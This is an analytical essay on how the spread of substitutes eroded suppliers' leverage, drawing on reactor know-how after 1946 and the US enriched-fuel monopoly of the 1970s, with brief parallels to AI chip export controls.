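# How the Free Spread of a Technology Weakened Its Suppliers' Leverage: Historical Cases

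## What supplier leverage is and how substitutes reduce it

Supplier leverage is the influence a supplier gains over others because they need something that only it can provide. The supplier may be a company, a state, or a group of states that agree on what to sell and to whom. Governments have drawn this influence from reactor fuel, fast computers, encryption software, satellite images and precision machinery, and more recently from the chips and models used in artificial intelligence (AI). They have used it to keep weapons out of rivals' hands and to win promises from friendlier countries. Substitutes, meaning other ways to get the same use without the supplier's permission, weaken this influence. They may come from a second seller, a domestic industry, a thief or a website, and some cost little or nothing to obtain.

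In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) treated power as a property of a relationship, with A's power over B equal to B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants what A controls and falls with how easily and cheaply B can get it elsewhere. A large exporter may therefore have little power over a buyer with another seller nearby. Emerson also listed four ways an unequal relationship can become more balanced. The weaker party can want the thing less or develop other sources. The stronger party can come to want something the weaker one controls, or can lose its own alternatives, as happens when its customers band together. Most of what follows is about developing other sources.

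### Denial and inducement

A supplier can use access in two ways. Denial means withholding access to keep a capability from someone. Inducement means offering access in return for a commitment, such as accepting inspections or giving up a weapons programme. The United States used inducement when it offered India commercial nuclear technology in exchange for joining non-proliferation efforts. It uses denial when it tries to keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China.

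The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, base their account of economic power on the fact that inducement needs the target's consent. A government can give orders to its own firms but has no legal authority over foreign ones, so a foreign target will comply only if complying leaves it better off than refusing. They call this the participation constraint. The target's inside option is what it gets by complying, and its outside option is what it gets by refusing. A promise raises the first and a threat lowers the second. In a single round, promises and threats work equally well because only the gap between the options matters. A substitute narrows that gap by improving the target's outside option.

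When a supplier practices denial in the strict sense, it wants the other side to go without the technology and asks for nothing in return. It therefore doesn't need the other side's consent or have to keep a bargain attractive. Whether denial works depends only on whether the other side can do the work by some other means.

In practice the uses overlap, and the political scientist David Baldwin explained why in *The Power of Positive Sanctions*. Whether withholding something counts as a punishment depends on what the recipient expected when the supplier began trying to influence it. Refusing a Christmas bonus means something different the day before an employer traditionally pays it than the day after. A first shipment of reactor fuel is a reward, but after ten years of shipments, when the recipient has built power stations that depend on them, stopping them is a punishment. The supplier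 can then make a threat that it could not make when it signed the contract.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger show in an extension of their model that firms expecting a cut-off move production home before it comes, so the threat loses force before it is used. Offers mostly avoid this problem because they leave the recipient's alternatives unchanged, which gives it less reason to develop new ones. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), by the same economists, gives some evidence that threats have this effect. It used language models to read company earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to US semiconductor controls with more research and development at home. The finding does not show how many of these efforts will produce a substitute.

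### When an offer stops being worth taking

An offer of access holds while the value of the supplied access, minus the value of the best substitute, exceeds the cost of the commitment. With A for access, S for the substitute and C for the commitment:

A − S > C

The left-hand side is the capability gap, the difference between what the supplier offers and the best substitute the recipient can use. An excellent machine in a third country does not count as a substitute if that country refuses to sell it, and neither does a stolen design that nobody in the recipient country can build from.

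Suppose a country values access to a foreign machine at 100 units a year. In return, the supplier wants inspectors in the country's laboratories, which the country counts as a loss of 30 a year. The country's own engineers can already build a machine worth 40 a year, and that value rises by 15 each year. At first, accepting the offer gives the country 100 − 30 = 70 and refusing gives it 40, so it accepts. After two years its own machine is worth 70, so the two choices are equally good, and after that refusing is better.

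If the supplied machine also improves by 15 a year, the gap stays at 60 and the offer holds for as long as both keep improving at that pace. In an intermediate case, the supplied machine keeps improving, but the country gains nothing extra from improvement above 130.

| Years from start | Value of substitute | Gap if supplied machine stays at 100 | Gap if it gains 15 a year | Gap if it gains 15 a year but value stops at 130 |
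|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 55 | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 85 | 15 | 60 | 45 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 30 |

With the ceiling, the offer lasts four years instead of two and then fails like the first one. When there is no ceiling and both products improve at steady rates, the time left is the spare value in the offer (A − S − C, here 30) divided by the rate at which the gap between the products closes. If the supplied machine gained 10 a year and the substitute gained 15, the gap would close by 5 a year and the offer would last six years. We therefore learn little from the substitute's rate of improvement unless we also know the supplier's.

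The supplier can prolong its leverage in other ways. It can demand less. In the first case, cutting its demand from 30 to 15 would keep the offer acceptable for a third year. It can also try to hold back the substitute, usually by persuading other sellers to apply the same rule, but this fails if a rival stays out. In a separate model of competing great powers, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger find that a stronger rival with similar exports gives the countries under pressure a better outside option.

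*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) analyzes the same race in AI. It starts from the falling cost of training. Teaching a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Cheaper training has an access effect, because more people can afford any given level of performance, and a performance effect, because the biggest spenders also get more for their money. Followers reach last year's level while leaders move ahead, so the gap can persist. It shrinks when there is a ceiling on useful performance, as with programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s. The paper's conceptual model initially assumes that everyone shares equally in the efficiency gains, but Pilz and colleagues think the leaders gain more because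 their spending grows faster and they keep some methods to themselves.

A supplier can lose the ability to deny a technology and still be able to offer it as an inducement, because the access effect defeats denial while the performance effect keeps the inducement alive. Suppose the supplier in the invented case wanted to keep the country from designing a certain missile, and the design work needs a machine rated at 50. After one year the country's own machine is at 55, so denial has failed. Yet if the supplied machine is improving by 15 a year, the country would still accept inspectors to get it. Denial depends on whether the country's own machine meets the minimum for a particular purpose, while inducement depends on how much better the supplied machine is.

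How much a supplier loses when a small alternative appears is a separate matter, and here the mathematics is less forgiving than the straight lines of the example. For a threat to cut off technology, Clayton and colleagues derive the target's loss as

loss = β × γ ÷ (ς − 1) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − Ω))

where Ω is the share of the target's technology spending that goes to the supplier and its allies, ς (above 1) measures how easily one technology replaces another, γ is the weight of technology in production, and β reflects returns to scale. Raising ς from 2 to 5 cuts the loss to a quarter if the share stays the same. The share enters through a logarithm, so the last few points of control matter most. At 95 percent the logarithm is about 3.0, at 85 percent about 1.9, and at 75 percent about 1.4. The first ten points lost cost the supplier twice as much leverage as the next ten. In their 2026 article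 the three economists draw the lesson that leverage dissipates quickly once a target has 15 percent of its supply from elsewhere. Their own formula supports a steep fall, but it leaves the supplier with over 60 percent of its earlier hold.

The simple rule assumes that a country can drop its commitment in any year, but many commitments are harder to reverse. A country that has dismantled a laboratory would have to pay to rebuild it, and that expense may keep it in the bargain for some time after the bargain stops being worth its yearly cost. The difficulty of leaving also makes countries wary of signing. If the supplier in the first case had demanded five years of inspections with no way out, the yearly gaps over those five years would have totaled 150, the same as the cost, so a country that foresaw the substitute would have had no reason to sign. No offer can make up for some commitments,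 such as renouncing a weapon that a government believes keeps it in power.

A wider technological gap is not always better for the supplier, because supplier and recipient must each expect the other to keep the bargain. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model a technology race in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear sites and helps states run them. In their model, the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees to leave one dangerous line of research alone. When the rewards for coming first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A leader that is far ahead has no need to keep its side of the bargain, and a laggard that foresees this will not give up the dangerous research. Sharing knowledge partly solves this problem, because the laggard can still resume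 the race if the leader stops sharing, whereas a laggard that receives cash instead falls steadily further behind. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews similar proposals for AI, in which a share in AI resources and technology could draw in states that are not at the frontier.

### What can spread

"Technology" covers things that spread in very different ways, so officials who tried to control it had to divide it into categories. *Soviet Acquisition of Western Technology* (1982), a report by the US Central Intelligence Agency, includes a definition that ranges from scientific knowledge, technical information and know-how to critical materials, key manufacturing and test equipment, and end products. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1976), which advises the Pentagon, had earlier concluded that control of design and manufacturing know-how was the part vital to American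 superiority. Both documents give little attention to things that a computer can copy or services that a supplier provides day by day, which have since become important.

A published idea is the easiest form of technology to get and the hardest to take back, because anyone who can read the journal has it. But readers may learn only that a method works. A copyable file, such as a computer program, gives its recipient a working product that they can use without understanding it. The trained parameters of an AI model are files of this kind, and an open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Pilz and colleagues describe the release of parameters as an irreversible step in which the developer gives up all further control. Designs fall between ideas and files. Drawings and specifications are as easy to copy as any document, but the recipient still has to build the product.

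Building a substitute often takes tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, describe it as embodied in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. It spreads when people who have it move, or when a new group repeats the work until it acquires the skill. They argue that even nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge, which is one reason to expect some technologies to spread slowly.

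Equipment and materials are physical, so someone has to make and ship each unit, and customs officers can stop it. A machine keeps working after its supplier turns hostile, at least until it needs a part, whereas fuel runs out. Continuing services, such as maintenance, software updates or use of a model that stays on its developer's computers, give the supplier the most leverage because it can end them at any time. Suppliers of materials and services regain leverage at every renewal, while suppliers of files or ideas have it only until they release them.

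Most capabilities need several of these ingredients together. A country may have the published theory and a full set of drawings but lack people who have run the plant, or the metal to feed it. Whoever controls the missing piece then has leverage. If few suppliers can provide that piece and others cannot quickly replace them, it is a choke point. A supplier can therefore keep its influence after one ingredient spreads by offering one that other countries still lack.

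### Four dates

Four dates, where the historical record allows them, show how long a supplier's position lasted.

The first is the start of exclusive supply, when one supplier, or one group acting together, became the only source. Invention alone does not mark this start, because a prototype that nobody else can buy gives its owner an advantage but no customers to influence.

The second is the arrival of the first independent source, meaning one that does not need the first supplier's permission. This excludes licensees and allies bound by the same export rules. If the newcomer asks its customers for similar promises, the date marks the end of exclusive supply but not of the conditions attached to it.

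The third is the point at which a cheap or free substitute became good enough for most users. This is the least certain of the four because it depends on a judgement about what users need, and the users who interest governments often have different needs from the rest. A program that satisfies almost every office may be useless to a weapons laboratory. US export law applies a narrower test, called foreign availability, to determine whether a controlled item can be obtained from abroad in comparable quality and sufficient quantity.

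The fourth is the date the supplier relaxed its rule, by lifting a ban, raising a threshold or dropping a condition. Governments usually publish such decisions, so this date tends to be the most certain. Its significance depends on how long before or after the third date it falls. A supplier that relaxes its rule years after a good substitute has become common has been hurting its own exporters for little in return. One that relaxes its rule earlier may be trying to keep its customers from turning to the substitute, or may have given in to its own industry. We can't tell which from the date alone.

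## Reactor know-how: from secrecy to open publication, 1946 to 1970

A nuclear reactor sustains a chain reaction in uranium. The reaction gives off heat and turns part of the uranium into plutonium, which can serve as the explosive in an atomic bomb. When the Second World War ended, only people who had worked on the American bomb project and its British and Canadian branches knew how to build a reactor. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, which explained the principles of the project, but kept the technical details secret.

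Congress turned that secrecy into law a year later with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which forbade any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against destructive uses existed. The act also created a category called restricted data, which covered all information about making weapons, producing plutonium or enriched uranium, and using those materials to generate power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) judged safe to publish. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

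Congress also promised to share industrial information once safeguards existed, so on paper the law was an inducement. But only an international agreement could meet that condition, and the United States and the Soviet Union never reached one. No friendly government could qualify on its own, so in practice the law denied the information even to the British and French, whose scientists had contributed to the wartime work. A wartime agreement with Washington also barred the British from helping anyone else.

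### The Dutch and Norwegian reactor

Norway and the Netherlands were the first smaller countries to get around these restrictions. Norway had the only plant outside North America that made heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Heavy water slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, so a reactor that contains it can run on natural uranium, which has not been enriched to raise its share of the isotope uranium-235.

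The Netherlands had the uranium because of the physicist Wander de Haas. In March 1939 he heard from a colleague in Paris about early results on nuclear fission, and he persuaded the prime minister to order ten tons of uranium oxide from a Belgian mining firm. The 200 barrels stayed in a locked basement in Delft throughout the German occupation, and the Germans never found them (Kleemans and Wilschut 2023, *Splitting atoms together*).

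Neither country had a reactor design. In the summer of 1946 the Norwegian astrophysicist Gunnar Randers and the engineer Odd Dahl toured American universities and laboratories to gather the information they needed for one. Randers had worked in Chicago in the same building as Enrico Fermi, whose team started the first reactor there in 1942. His old acquaintances talked freely because most of them expected the government to release the secrets soon. He came home knowing the average number of neutrons each fission releases, which the US government did not declassify until 1950.

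A Dutch request that year was less successful. The physicist Jaap Kistemaker and a colleague in Copenhagen asked the American physicist Ernest Lawrence whether he could release anything about the calutron, a machine that separates uranium isotopes with magnets. Lawrence replied that the calutron was one of the most secret parts of the bomb project (Kleemans 2023, *Dreams of Declassification*).

Britain's Ministry of Supply refused several Norwegian requests for help in 1947 and 1948 (Forland, 1997, *Norway's Nuclear Odyssey*). France was more willing. French scientists who had worked on the wartime reactor in Canada started a similar one at home in December 1948, and they needed Norwegian heavy water. In return, they let Dahl spend weeks studying their reactor and sent Norway 50 tons of graphite, which reflects stray neutrons back into the core. A little over three years after the war, France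 had become the first independent source of reactor know-how.

French help soon came with its own conditions. In October 1949 Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French programme, offered Norway uranium if it would sign a formal agreement and acknowledge the reactor as French-Norwegian. He also offered to teach the Norwegians how to extract plutonium if they kept the method secret. The Norwegian government turned him down in March 1950. It did not want a larger partner to take over, and it feared the American reaction because Joliot-Curie was a Communist. American influence still limited Norway's choices, though by then that influence came more from the alliance than from reactor secrets.

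By then Norway had a better offer. The Dutch physicist Hans Kramers had visited early in 1950 and revealed the hidden uranium. The reactor at Kjeller, near Oslo, was almost finished but had no fuel, so Kramers and Randers immediately agreed to work together.

But neither country could refine the oxide. Randers had planned to use it unrefined, in compacted blocks, but American data on how well it conducts heat were secret. Kramers and John Cockcroft, the head of Britain's atomic research, calculated a value themselves. Their value was far too low, so they wrongly concluded that the blocks would overheat and break up. Cockcroft then exchanged some of the Dutch oxide for British uranium metal, in rods that did not suit Britain's own plutonium reactors. Forland writes that the British were now ready to go ahead with or without American consent. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction on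 30 June 1951, according to IFE, the Norwegian institute that built it.

The shortage of uranium was a bigger obstacle for the partners than secrecy, which had led to a wrong calculation and several detours. By early 1950 they had a design and an almost complete reactor, but Britain and the United States controlled nearly all the uranium in the West.

Washington began to relent before the reactor ran. In February 1950 American, British and Canadian officials met at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, and agreed to declassify low-power research reactors entirely. They described the French and Norwegian reactors as an "international problem" that would almost disappear if they released the design of the first American heavy-water reactor. In June the AEC told the partners that it would not help them but did not object to their "modest developments".

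In August 1953 the Kjeller laboratory hosted a conference on heavy-water reactors with delegates from 18 countries. The AEC declassified data on its own reactors for the meeting. A British delegate reported that Alvin Weinberg, of the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was "absolutely horrified" at how much American information the Europeans already had.

Many of the Dutch and Norwegian scientists believed they had forced these changes. Kistemaker credited the calutron he built in Amsterdam, which produced its first enriched uranium in 1953. Kleemans doubts this, with good reason. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in August 1949, and officials at Harwell reasoned that secrecy should now protect the American lead over the Soviets, since other countries' programmes posed no threat. They also assumed that the Soviets had probably already separated milligrams of uranium-235, three years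 before Kistemaker did.

A reactor like the Norwegian one could not have made enough plutonium for a bomb in any useful time either. By Kleemans's rule of thumb, a reactor makes about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, and the Nagasaki bomb contained roughly six kilograms. Norway's nuclear regulator, DSA, lists the Kjeller reactor at 400 kilowatts, so making that much would have taken it about 41 years of continuous running.

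### From secrecy to supply

Congress made a limited exception in October 1951, when it passed Public Law 235 to let the AEC share certain restricted data with other nations. By April 1953 American officials wanted to go much further. At another declassification conference, they proposed releasing a large body of reactor data to British and other Western European projects. The release would require a new law.

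President Eisenhower announced the policy that December in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly. According to Kleemans, his government wanted to soften the military image of atomic energy and open the way for a commercial industry, while strengthening its own military lead.

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress kept a ban on exchanging restricted data until international safeguards existed, but a new section 144 made an exception for governments that signed an agreement guaranteeing they would not use what they received for weapons or any other military purpose. A country could now meet the terms by itself, which had been impossible under the 1946 Act. Under such agreements, the United States could offer research reactors and enriched fuel and ask in return to inspect how the recipient used them.

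The Dutch accepted quickly, deciding in 1955 to buy a complete American reactor with enriched fuel instead of building a second one with Norway. They also distanced themselves from Kjeller because they feared that the connection would complicate the agreement they were negotiating with Washington. They already had a share in a working reactor and the skills to build more, so American know-how alone could not have persuaded them. Kleemans and Wilschut conclude that by selling reactors complete with fuel, the United States regained some control over its allies' programmes. Fuel was still scarce, and it later became a bargaining tool.

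Reactor know-how became public at the UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, held in Geneva from 8 to 20 August 1955. The IAEA, in *The Geneva Conference*, counted 1,428 participants and 1,067 papers from 38 governments. The second conference, in 1958, had 2,135 papers from 46 governments and six international organizations. The United Nations' *Proceedings of the International Conference on the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* (1956) include a 389-page volume on power reactors.

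The American delegation brought an encyclopaedia of its experimental results for the 72 nations attending, according to *Industrial Use of Atom*, a newspaper report from the conference. *Geneva Conference* (Physics Today, 1955) reported that the AEC had also announced it would build a small research reactor in Geneva for demonstration. The Soviet delegation described its first atomic power station in detail.

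The United States relaxed its rule for small research reactors 14 months after the French reactor started and 16 months before the Norwegian one did, but it waited until 1954 to do so for larger reactors. The Geneva papers are the best candidate for a free substitute that was good enough for most governments, which wanted to train scientists and plan power stations. Governments that wanted bomb material needed more than papers. The United States kept guarding enrichment technology, and by 1960 it was asking the Dutch and West Germans to classify their own research on centrifuge enrichment.

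### What the bargain bought

The United States published reactor know-how, which ended its leverage over that knowledge, but it also supplied reactors, fuel and heavy water, to which it could still attach conditions. This history can be read as a giveaway, in which the United States threw away leverage it could have used for longer. It can also be read as a good trade, in which the United States gave up knowledge that was about to lose its value and got safeguards in return, meaning inspections and records that show whether nuclear material stays in civilian use. Both readings do not separate the publication of know-how from the supply of equipment and materials.

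The argument for publishing goes back to 1948, when officials preparing for a declassification conference wrote that even perfect secrecy does not protect a scientific fact indefinitely, and that once a capable rival discovers the fact independently, secrecy only hampers those who practise it and their friends. The Norwegian reactor supports this argument, but Norway was unusually well placed. It had heavy water, friends in Chicago and Paris, a partner with hidden uranium and, eventually, British uranium metal. Governments without these advantages would have needed American know-how for longer, and Washington could probably have charged them for it for some years after 1955.

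But it would not have had them to itself, because France was already helping others, and early in 1956 the Soviet Union offered Norway slightly enriched uranium for a research reactor.

Suppliers did not always get strict safeguards in return for their help. When the United States negotiated a nuclear agreement in 1958 with Euratom, the atomic energy community of six Western European states, the Europeans insisted on running their own inspections. Israel asked the United States and Norway for heavy water in 1956. The Americans demanded safeguards, which the Israelis resisted, so Israel turned to Norway. Under a February 1959 deal, Israel received 20 tons that Norway had earlier sold to Britain, and British diplomats chose not to tell Washington. Norway settled for the right to check the heavy water while it was outside the reactor. Israel used the heavy water in the reactor programme that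 produced its plutonium.

India's CIRUS reactor is the strongest evidence against the bargain, because the Western suppliers provided the means themselves. Canada agreed to build it on 28 April 1956, under an aid programme called the Colombo Plan. The reactor was a copy of Canada's own NRX research reactor. *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), an archive summary of the agreement, records that India promised to use it for peaceful purposes only. Canada paid $9.5 million of the roughly $17 million cost, according to DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster*, a campaign report against Canadian reactor sales.

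The United States supplied the heavy water and obtained a similar promise. Neither supplier secured effective inspections. By Kleemans's rule of thumb, the NRX could make six kilograms of plutonium in 150 days at its full power of 40 megawatts, while the reactor at Kjeller would need 41 years.

In November 1970, eight months after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, which also promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, American diplomats warned India that using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor in explosives would breach its agreements, even if India called the explosions peaceful. Indian officials replied that they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, according to declassified documents reported in Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*. The reactor had by then been running for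 ten years with the American heavy water inside it, so the United States had little means of enforcing its warning. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with CIRUS plutonium and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (National Security Archive, 2011) describes the safeguards on both the reactor and the heavy water as weak.

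Defenders of the policy can answer that the suppliers had no international inspectors. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn notes that IAEA safeguards did not exist when Canada sold the reactor. The agency was founded in 1957, and its members were still negotiating their first safeguards document when Norway was selling heavy water to Israel. Defenders can also argue that CIRUS owed little to open publication. Canada designed the reactor, paid for much of it and trained the staff, so keeping the Geneva papers secret would not have stopped the project. On this view, the suppliers' mistake was handing over a large plutonium-producing reactor for a promise they could not check.

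That answer works better for Canada than for the United States. Forland writes that the United States was the only country that had developed methods for inspecting nuclear work abroad, and it insisted on safeguards when Israel asked for heavy water in 1956. It could have required the same of India. India might then have looked for another seller, as Israel did, although even Norway would not ship heavy water without some right to check on it.

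## Enriched fuel as a bargaining tool after reactor know-how had spread

After the Geneva conference of 1955, governments could learn reactor design from published papers, but they still needed fuel. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, while light-water reactors, which became the standard type for power stations, run on fuel enriched to around 3 percent. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in early 1975 that more than 90 percent of the world's power reactors would depend on enriched uranium in that decade. Only the United States sold enrichment to other countries on a large scale. France and Britain had plants, but these produced little more than each country needed.

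The US government had built three enrichment plants for its weapons programme, in Tennessee, Kentucky and Ohio, but by the 1970s it ran them mainly to fuel power stations. Customers normally sent in natural uranium and paid the AEC to enrich it. A 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 100,000 separative work units (SWU), the industry's measure of enrichment, each year. At the AEC's price in early 1975, these cost $4.2 million. That was small compared with the cost of an idle power station, and the customer had to buy again every year. The law also barred the AEC from supplying countries that had not signed an agreement for cooperation with the United States, so the US government could attach conditions.

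Sweden shows how enriched fuel worked as a bargaining tool while the American monopoly lasted. According to Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Sweden began its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to produce plutonium for weapons. But its reactors used American heavy water, and using them for a bomb would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that light-water reactors running on American enriched fuel would be cheaper. The United States kept the price of that fuel low to encourage such choices. The new reactors would make poorer bomb material and come under American inspection. Miller counts Sweden's dependence on American technology as one of several reasons it never built a weapon.

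### Article IV as an access bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 turned this kind of bargain into a general rule. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and states that had them promised to work towards disarmament. Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits the parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, describes the usual reading of the treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons forgo them in return for this access and progress on disarmament.

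Article IV has two weaknesses as an inducement. First, it does not settle whether the right to peaceful nuclear energy covers enrichment and reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel), either of which can supply a power station or a bomb. American governments have traditionally neither denied nor acknowledged a right to these processes. Second, if the right does cover them, a country can use the treaty to get the technology that would free it from its fuel supplier.

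The other weakness was that countries could often buy enriched fuel without signing the NPT. In 1974 the AEC allocated enrichment contracts to foreign customers that included Brazil, France, South Africa and Spain, none of which had joined the treaty. A country that could get the fuel anyway gained little by joining. Congress closed this gap for American exports in 1978, when it required customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, but the other main suppliers did not adopt the same rule until 1992.

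### How the United States lost its monopoly

The US government knew early that it would face competitors. By 1969 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were planning a joint project to enrich uranium with centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed. According to the National Security Archive's *History of Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy Detailed in New Collection*, the US government gave the project moderate support because it fitted the NPT and was an example of European cooperation, although it would create a new rival in the fuel market. The project became the company Urenco. France led a second group, Eurodif, with Italy, Belgium, Spain and Iran.

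The Soviet Union reached the market sooner. By early 1975 it had offered enrichment to several Western European countries and Japan at prices slightly below the AEC's and on more flexible terms, and had begun to sign contracts. It was the first independent source for utilities outside the Soviet bloc, about twenty years after the United States started supplying reactor fuel to its allies.

From 1973 the AEC imposed stricter terms, requiring customers to sign eight years before their first delivery and to commit for at least ten years. In March 1974 its Brussels office reported that Europeans had little interest, partly because they expected to buy from Urenco or Eurodif. By the end of May it expected requests for only seven European reactors, but by the 30 June deadline it had 33 formal requests from Western Europe. GAO attributed the change partly to the oil crisis, which had led governments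 to speed up their nuclear programmes, and partly to doubts about whether the European plants would be ready in time.

The AEC could not meet this demand. Its contracts already covered reactors totaling 273,000 megawatts of capacity, and the pending requests added another 91,000. The three plants could support about 320,000 at most. The AEC suspended signing in June, and in August it gave firm contracts to all 15 of the American applicants and 33 of the foreign ones. The other 45 foreign applicants received conditional contracts, which would take effect only if regulators approved the use of recycled plutonium as reactor fuel. President Nixon promised that the United States would supply these customers regardless. The AEC then stopped taking orders, expecting private companies to build the next plants, although none had firmly committed to do so.

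During the suspension, the AEC made an exception for Egypt, Israel and Iran because Nixon had promised fuel for one reactor each in Egypt and Israel and two in Iran. It also gave six firm contracts to Japan, which had applied early, two each to France and West Germany, and one each to Spain and Puerto Rico. Until then, the AEC had served customers in the order they applied, and officials considered this even-handed treatment a major asset in nuclear diplomacy. GAO warned that the United States might lose its leverage as the dominant supplier, including its influence over the spread of nuclear weapons.

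Much of the demand that filled the order book never appeared. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Proposed Briefing by DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979), a transcript of a public meeting, Commissioner Victor Gilinsky asked whether it had been clear that customers could not use fuel as fast as they had contracted for it. Bill Voigt, who ran the enrichment business at the Department of Energy, agreed that it had. In 1975 the government had let customers delay or cancel without penalty. But it did not offer new contracts until 1978, because successive administrations were trying to hand the business to private industry and Congress would not pass the necessary law.

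The closure helped the European companies by giving their governments a stronger reason to finish the plants and utilities a reason to sign with them. It does not fully explain the companies' rise, because their plans were older and the rush of June 1974 shows that their future customers still wanted American fuel as well.

Congress then set stricter conditions for the customers who remained. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made American exports conditional on safeguards at every nuclear facility in the recipient country, including those the United States had not supplied. American officials also began to renegotiate existing agreements. By 1979 a buyer needed American consent before it could reprocess or resell any uranium exported from the United States, even if the uranium had been mined elsewhere. Soon after the Act passed, some shipments stopped for three or four months while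 the negotiations it called for had not yet been agreed.

Customers left even though American enrichment was cheaper. Voigt told the commissioners that utilities had ended contracts for six German reactors and one Spanish one since mid-1978, a loss of about $1 billion in business. The Germans went to Urenco and the Spanish to Eurodif. The American price was $88.65 per SWU, which he said was $20 to $30 below the European companies' prices, so switching cost an extra $2 million to $3 million a year for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. Voigt acknowledged that the West German government had pressed its utilities to buy from Urenco, so the departures cannot be attributed to the Act alone. But the utilities had also told him that they worried about getting their fuel out of the United States, and one said that it could face prosecution at home if it failed to produce. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff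 wrote in the same year that Europeans saw American policy as "erratic, disruptive and restrictive".

The American offer became much less attractive because Congress demanded a greater commitment from customers just as they were gaining an alternative. Eurodif produced its first saleable fuel in 1979, and both European companies expected to reach full output in 1982, according to The Christian Science Monitor's January 1981 report *Enriching uranium for nuclear fuel*. World capacity was by then twice world demand, at 30,000 tons of separative work a year against 15,000, so a dissatisfied customer could easily find another seller.

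| Date | United States | Western Europe | Soviet Union or Russia | What the figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mid-1970s | Dominant | Little for export | Few sales to the West | Supply to the Western world |
| January 1981 | About two thirds | Nearly one third | 7% | World capacity |
| 1998 | 37% | 34% (Eurodif 23%, Urenco 11%) | Part of the remaining 29% | World market |
| Most recent | | | 44% | World capacity |

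These figures show the direction of change, but they don't form a consistent series. The newspaper's shares for 1981 add up to more than 100 percent, and its Soviet figure is probably too low. Voigt said the Soviet Union was selling Europe about 3 million SWU, which alone would be a tenth of the capacity the newspaper reported for the whole world. The 1998 figures, from the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, overstate the American position for a different reason. USEC, the company that had taken over the government's plants, was also reselling Russian enrichment work. Under a contract that the Department of Energy (2007) dates to January 1994, it sold customers fuel that Russia had made by diluting uranium from weapons.

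Nuclear Engineering International reports that by about 1990 most of the world's utilities could buy from any of the four main producers, so that is a fair date for when most users had a good enough substitute, though they still had to pay for it. The United States had offered more flexible contracts when it reopened its order book in 1978, but it kept the political conditions of that year. Other governments eventually adopted the main one, safeguards on all of a customer's facilities, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states founded in the 1970s, began requiring in 1992. By 2017 the group included 11 of the 12 countries that produced fuel rods for light-water reactors. Together, the sellers could impose a condition that no single seller could any longer impose alone.

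### Why some bargains worked and others failed

The bargains of the 1970s took place during this change, and fuel was only one part of each. In most, the United States wanted a country to give up reprocessing or enrichment, and it could offer or withhold reactors, fuel, loans, weapons and military protection.

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, decided in December 1974 to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. He had reason to doubt American protection, since the United States had told him in 1970 that it would cut its forces in the country from 63,000 to 42,000, and it was improving relations with China. In 1975 his government negotiated with France for a pilot reprocessing plant. Top American officials threatened to end their help with South Korea's civilian nuclear programme and withdraw the remaining troops, and Canada threatened to stop South Korea from acquiring power reactors.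 South Korea joined the NPT in April 1975 and gave up the French plant that December.

Cleary attributes this success less to American diplomacy than to the wider relationship between the two countries. The United States was South Korea's largest trading partner, held much of its debt and supplied the weapons it was using to modernize its army. Without American troops, South Korea might have been unable to deter the North, at least for some time. South Korea could get the technology from France, which was willing to sell it the reprocessing plant, but it had no substitute for the troops.

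Fuel seems to have mattered more in Taiwan. The island imported over 80 percent of its energy, mostly as oil, and had built its economic plans around nuclear power stations that would run on American fuel. Miller cites a 1977 meeting at which most officials argued that Taiwan had to accept American demands, because nuclear power would soon provide half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Even so, Miller argues that American threats to stop protecting Taiwan and cut off aid played a key role in ending its weapons programme, as similar threats did in South Korea.

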